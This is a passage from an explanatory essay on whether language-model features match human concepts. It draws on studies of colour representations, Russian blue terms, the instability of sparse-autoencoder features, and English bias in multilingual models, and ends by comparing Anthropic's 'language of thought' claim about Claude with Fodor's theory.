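If a feature and a human concept differ on one text in a thousand, a test with 300 texts misses the difference 74% of the time. A test with 3,000 texts misses it 5% of the time.

This also limits what general resemblances to human thought can show. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the relations among concepts derived from language models approximate human meaning, although the models learn from text alone. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* compared models with the brain activity of native English, Chinese and French speakers listening to the same story. A mapping from a model's internal vectors to brain activity, fitted on speakers of one language, also predicted brain activity in speakers of the other languages.

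These results make it unlikely that the models organise the world in a wholly alien way, but they are weaker evidence that particular concepts match human ones. For example, all the listeners heard the same scenes in the same order, so a mapping based only on each scene's topic might also carry over.

Colour allows a more precise comparison because scientists have measured how similar colours look to people. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) gave six models colour descriptions such as "dark green" in several languages. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare which colours the models represented as similar. Average agreement between pairs of languages was moderate before the first layer, at 0.56 to 0.71, and fell to 0.29 to 0.56 by the last layer. Agreement with human colour perception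 was much lower, at about 0.2 or less for most descriptions.

Loyola and colleagues conclude that the languages share a pattern in how people write about colours more than in how colours look. This is a useful warning that representations can match across languages without matching what people perceive. But the languages agreed most before the model had done any processing, so similar spellings may account for part of the agreement. Obscure names in the English descriptions, such as "shark skin", may also account for part of the poor match with perception. Descriptions with a basic colour word scored 0.31 to 0.41 on that match at their best layer, while the rest scored only 0.07 to 0.10.

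Larger models can rate colour similarity much more as people do. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 how similar the colours in each pair were. Its answers correlated with human judgements at 0.84 when the colours were given as numerical codes and 0.79 when they were given only as names. The correlation was higher for musical pitch (0.92) and lower for consonants (0.57). The two studies used different models and measures, so they don't contradict each other. A model may also encode which colours look alike without arranging its hidden states mainly by that similarity. In Loyola and colleagues' tests, a simple classifier separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy using one layer of Mistral-7B.

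### Features that change between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only the random starting values. With 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% appeared in both. If features were human concepts that the model had learned, we might expect any good method to find the same ones each time. Based on their result, the researchers regard a set of features as a useful way of dividing up hidden states, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

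This does not make the model's concepts arbitrary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild hidden states and predict text. The features that don't reappear have little effect on their own and mostly respond to rare surface details. As a group, though, they occupy similar regions of the hidden states in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders divide the same region in different ways. In two dimensions, for example,

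$$\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + 4\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

One autoencoder might describe this state with two features and another with a single feature in a different direction, and both would reconstruct it perfectly. This is similar to Quine's two translation manuals, except that researchers can look for further evidence by checking which features affect the later layers.

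Instability would support the rival view more strongly if retraining the language model itself changed the features. So far, the evidence points more toward stable large-scale structure. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* found that even models trained on different languages line up fairly well after a rotation. But two models could have the same broad arrangement of countries and animals and still differ in where many individual boundaries fall.

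The lack of a single-token name is weak evidence that a feature isn't a human concept. Nanda argues in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that a model which splits numbers into digits probably still has a direction for twenty-two, although no single token names it. The J-lens would miss that direction, even though twenty-two is a human concept. The lens's word directions account for little of the variance in hidden states but much of the causal effect, which is evidence for human concepts in the part of the computation that the J-lens can read. Most of the model's features lie outside that part, where model-specific abstractions would be easiest to overlook.

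### Two Russian words for blue

Languages that divide a domain differently are harder cases. Russian has no single basic word for blue, so speakers have to choose between "siniy" for darker blues and "goluboy" for lighter ones. A code shared by English and Russian could handle this difference in several ways.

| Division in the shared code | What researchers would find in the middle layers |
|---|---|
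| The English one | The same feature for navy and sky blue in both languages, with the Russian word chosen later |
| The Russian one | Separate features for dark and light blue in both languages, which lead to the same English word |
| Both | A general feature for blue, and separate ones for dark and light blue |
| Neither | Features with boundaries elsewhere, for instance between blues that occur in texts about the sea and about clothes |

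The last result would be the best evidence for a model-specific abstraction. The first three would involve human categories, but not necessarily ones that every speaker shares. "Human concept" is ambiguous because English and Russian speakers may not have the same concept of blue.

Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, found that Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when one was siniy and the other goluboy. English speakers showed no such advantage. The advantage disappeared when Russian speakers did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial task. This suggests that silent naming helped them, and that the difference may not lie in how they see the colours.

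Later work has weakened the case for a difference in early perception. Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (2026) report in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* that early electrical responses in the brain reflect hue, saturation and contrast, not colour categories. If people see blue in much the same way whatever their language, the Russian division may belong more to the words than to a deeper concept. A model that has a general feature for blue and chooses the Russian word late might then be fairly close to a human speaker.

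Labels can nevertheless change how a network divides colours. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* describes a network (not a language model) that learned different labels for two shades of blue and the same label for two shades of green. It had an average of 29.1 neurons specific to one shade of blue, compared with 26.4 in a purely perceptual version. The number shared between the greens rose much more, from 6.1 to 15.8. If language models behave similarly, an English label that covers all blues might merge them more than two Russian labels separate them.

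Marjieh and colleagues tested how GPT-4 names colours in English and Russian. They gave it numerical codes for 330 colours and a list of 15 names to choose from, then compared its choices with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers.

| Most common Russian name | Colours in GPT-4's answers | Colours in Russian speakers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Siniy (dark blue) | 18 | 29 |
| Goluboy (light blue) | 33 | 26 |
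| Fioletovyy (violet) | 27 | 32 |
| Lilovyy (lilac) | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4 distinguished the two blues, although it used "goluboy" for more colours than people did. On a scale where 1 means identical colour maps and 0 means chance agreement, it scored 0.54 in Russian, only slightly below its 0.59 in English. This counts against a simple pivot through the word "blue", which would give the last layers no way to choose between the Russian words. But English can express the difference as "dark blue" and "light blue", so a pivot through phrases could produce the same answers. The study did not examine hidden states, and its results fit any of the first three arrangements in the table.

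### One word for two concepts

A word can also cover two things that another language names separately. The French "avocat" (lawyer or avocado) is an easy case because its two meanings are unrelated. If features represent concepts, the lawyer feature should be active when "avocat" means a lawyer and inactive when it means an avocado. Körner and colleagues' averaging experiment gave some support to this prediction.

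The Russian "ruka" is harder because it covers both the hand and the arm, and Russian speakers often don't need to say which they mean. Suppose a feature passes the translation test on sentences about holding a cup, because it is active on "hand" in English, "main" in French and "ruka" in Russian. Researchers could then try Russian sentences about someone with a ruka in plaster from shoulder to wrist. If the feature stayed active, it would be following the Russian word or a broader concept of a limb. If it became inactive, it would be following the distinction that English and French make.

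Neither result would reveal a model-specific abstraction. For that, the feature would have to make a distinction that no language makes, such as between limbs that hold things and limbs that don't. Even then, people could understand the distinction once someone described it, just as they can understand the idea of adding a number near 57. Asking whether people rely on a distinction is therefore more useful than asking whether they can name or understand it.

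### English distinctions in other languages

A shared code weighted toward English might impose English distinctions on other languages even if it contains no English words. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on one language may learn robust abstractions from it and then extend them to other languages. A model trained on a more balanced mixture might start with separate abstractions for each language and may never merge them. If they are right, the shared abstractions would be useful in many languages but still reflect the one they came from.

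*Generating Bilingual Pragmatic Color References* (2018), an early experiment with colour words, found mostly the opposite. It compared models that described colours in English, in Chinese or in both. The bilingual model kept the main contrasts of each language instead of averaging them, with two small exceptions. It used "橙色" (orange), although the Chinese-only model had no common word for orange, and it did not use "teal", which the English-only model often did. In the first case, an English distinction may have carried over into the model's Chinese. In the second, the lack of a distinction in Chinese may have affected its English. With only two words, both could also be accidents of training.

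In the bilingual models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained, the other language also moved English concepts along contrasts such as red and white. But a measure based on each concept's 25 nearest neighbours hardly changed. Its average increase beyond ordinary variation between training runs was 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.016 across comparisons. A second language therefore seems to change some of an English concept's associations more than it changes the concept's nearest neighbours. For example, the concept of a wedding dress might move toward red but stay near other clothes and ceremonies.

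If a shared code fixes the relations between concepts, those relations should change little with the language of the prompt. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) tested American and Chinese models with prompts in English and Chinese. Psychologists have reported that East Asian people pay more attention to context, and the models included more objects in landscapes when the prompt was in Chinese (10.7 on average, against 8.9). But the language of the prompt did not reliably change how the models related concepts. The paper suggests that these relations are stable in the models' shared space.

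We would expect that stability whether English distinctions dominated or the code favoured no language. The experiment would be more informative if it used concepts that English and Chinese speakers are known to group differently, and compared models trained mostly on English with models trained mostly on Chinese. So far, GPT-4's Russian colour names show that English does not always erase another language's distinctions. They don't rule out smaller shifts towards English, especially in languages with much less training text than Russian.

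### Fodor's language of thought

Anthropic suggests that Claude has "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". The phrase comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose 1975 book *The Language of Thought* argued that people think in an inner code that is not English or any other spoken language. On Fodor's account, this code has a grammar that combines symbols into structures like sentences, and thinking depends on how the symbols are arranged.

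Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that this explains why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They doubted that neural networks could explain it without building such a code themselves. A simple sum of features illustrates the difficulty:

$$v_{\text{John}} + v_{\text{loves}} + v_{\text{Mary}} = v_{\text{Mary}} + v_{\text{loves}} + v_{\text{John}}$$

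If a model represented only the concepts in a sentence, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would produce the same hidden state. The model also has to represent who loves whom, and counting the features that translations share does not show whether it does so in the same way in every language.

There is some evidence that Claude's features combine in a structured way. Its separate features for "opposite" and "small" resemble a code in which "opposite" applies to "small" and could equally apply to "hot". Claude can also use one result inside a larger calculation. When it completed the expression "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for adding 4 and 5 both pushed it toward answering 9 and supplied the 9 needed for the multiplication.

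Fodor's theory differs from Anthropic's account on where the code comes from. Fodor held that the code's basic concepts must be innate, because a learner already needs a code to form a first hypothesis about what a word means. Claude learned its shared features from text in natural languages. This could be a counterexample to Fodor's argument, or a sign that the features are not a language of thought in his sense.

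Anthropic's comparison is reasonable if it means only that Claude has an internal code that several languages share. A test in English, French and Chinese is not enough to call that code "universal", particularly as English is Claude's default output. The stronger comparison needs evidence about sentence structure. Researchers could give Claude the French sentence "Jean aime Marie" (Jean loves Marie), use features found in English to reverse who loves whom, and ask in French whom Marie loves.
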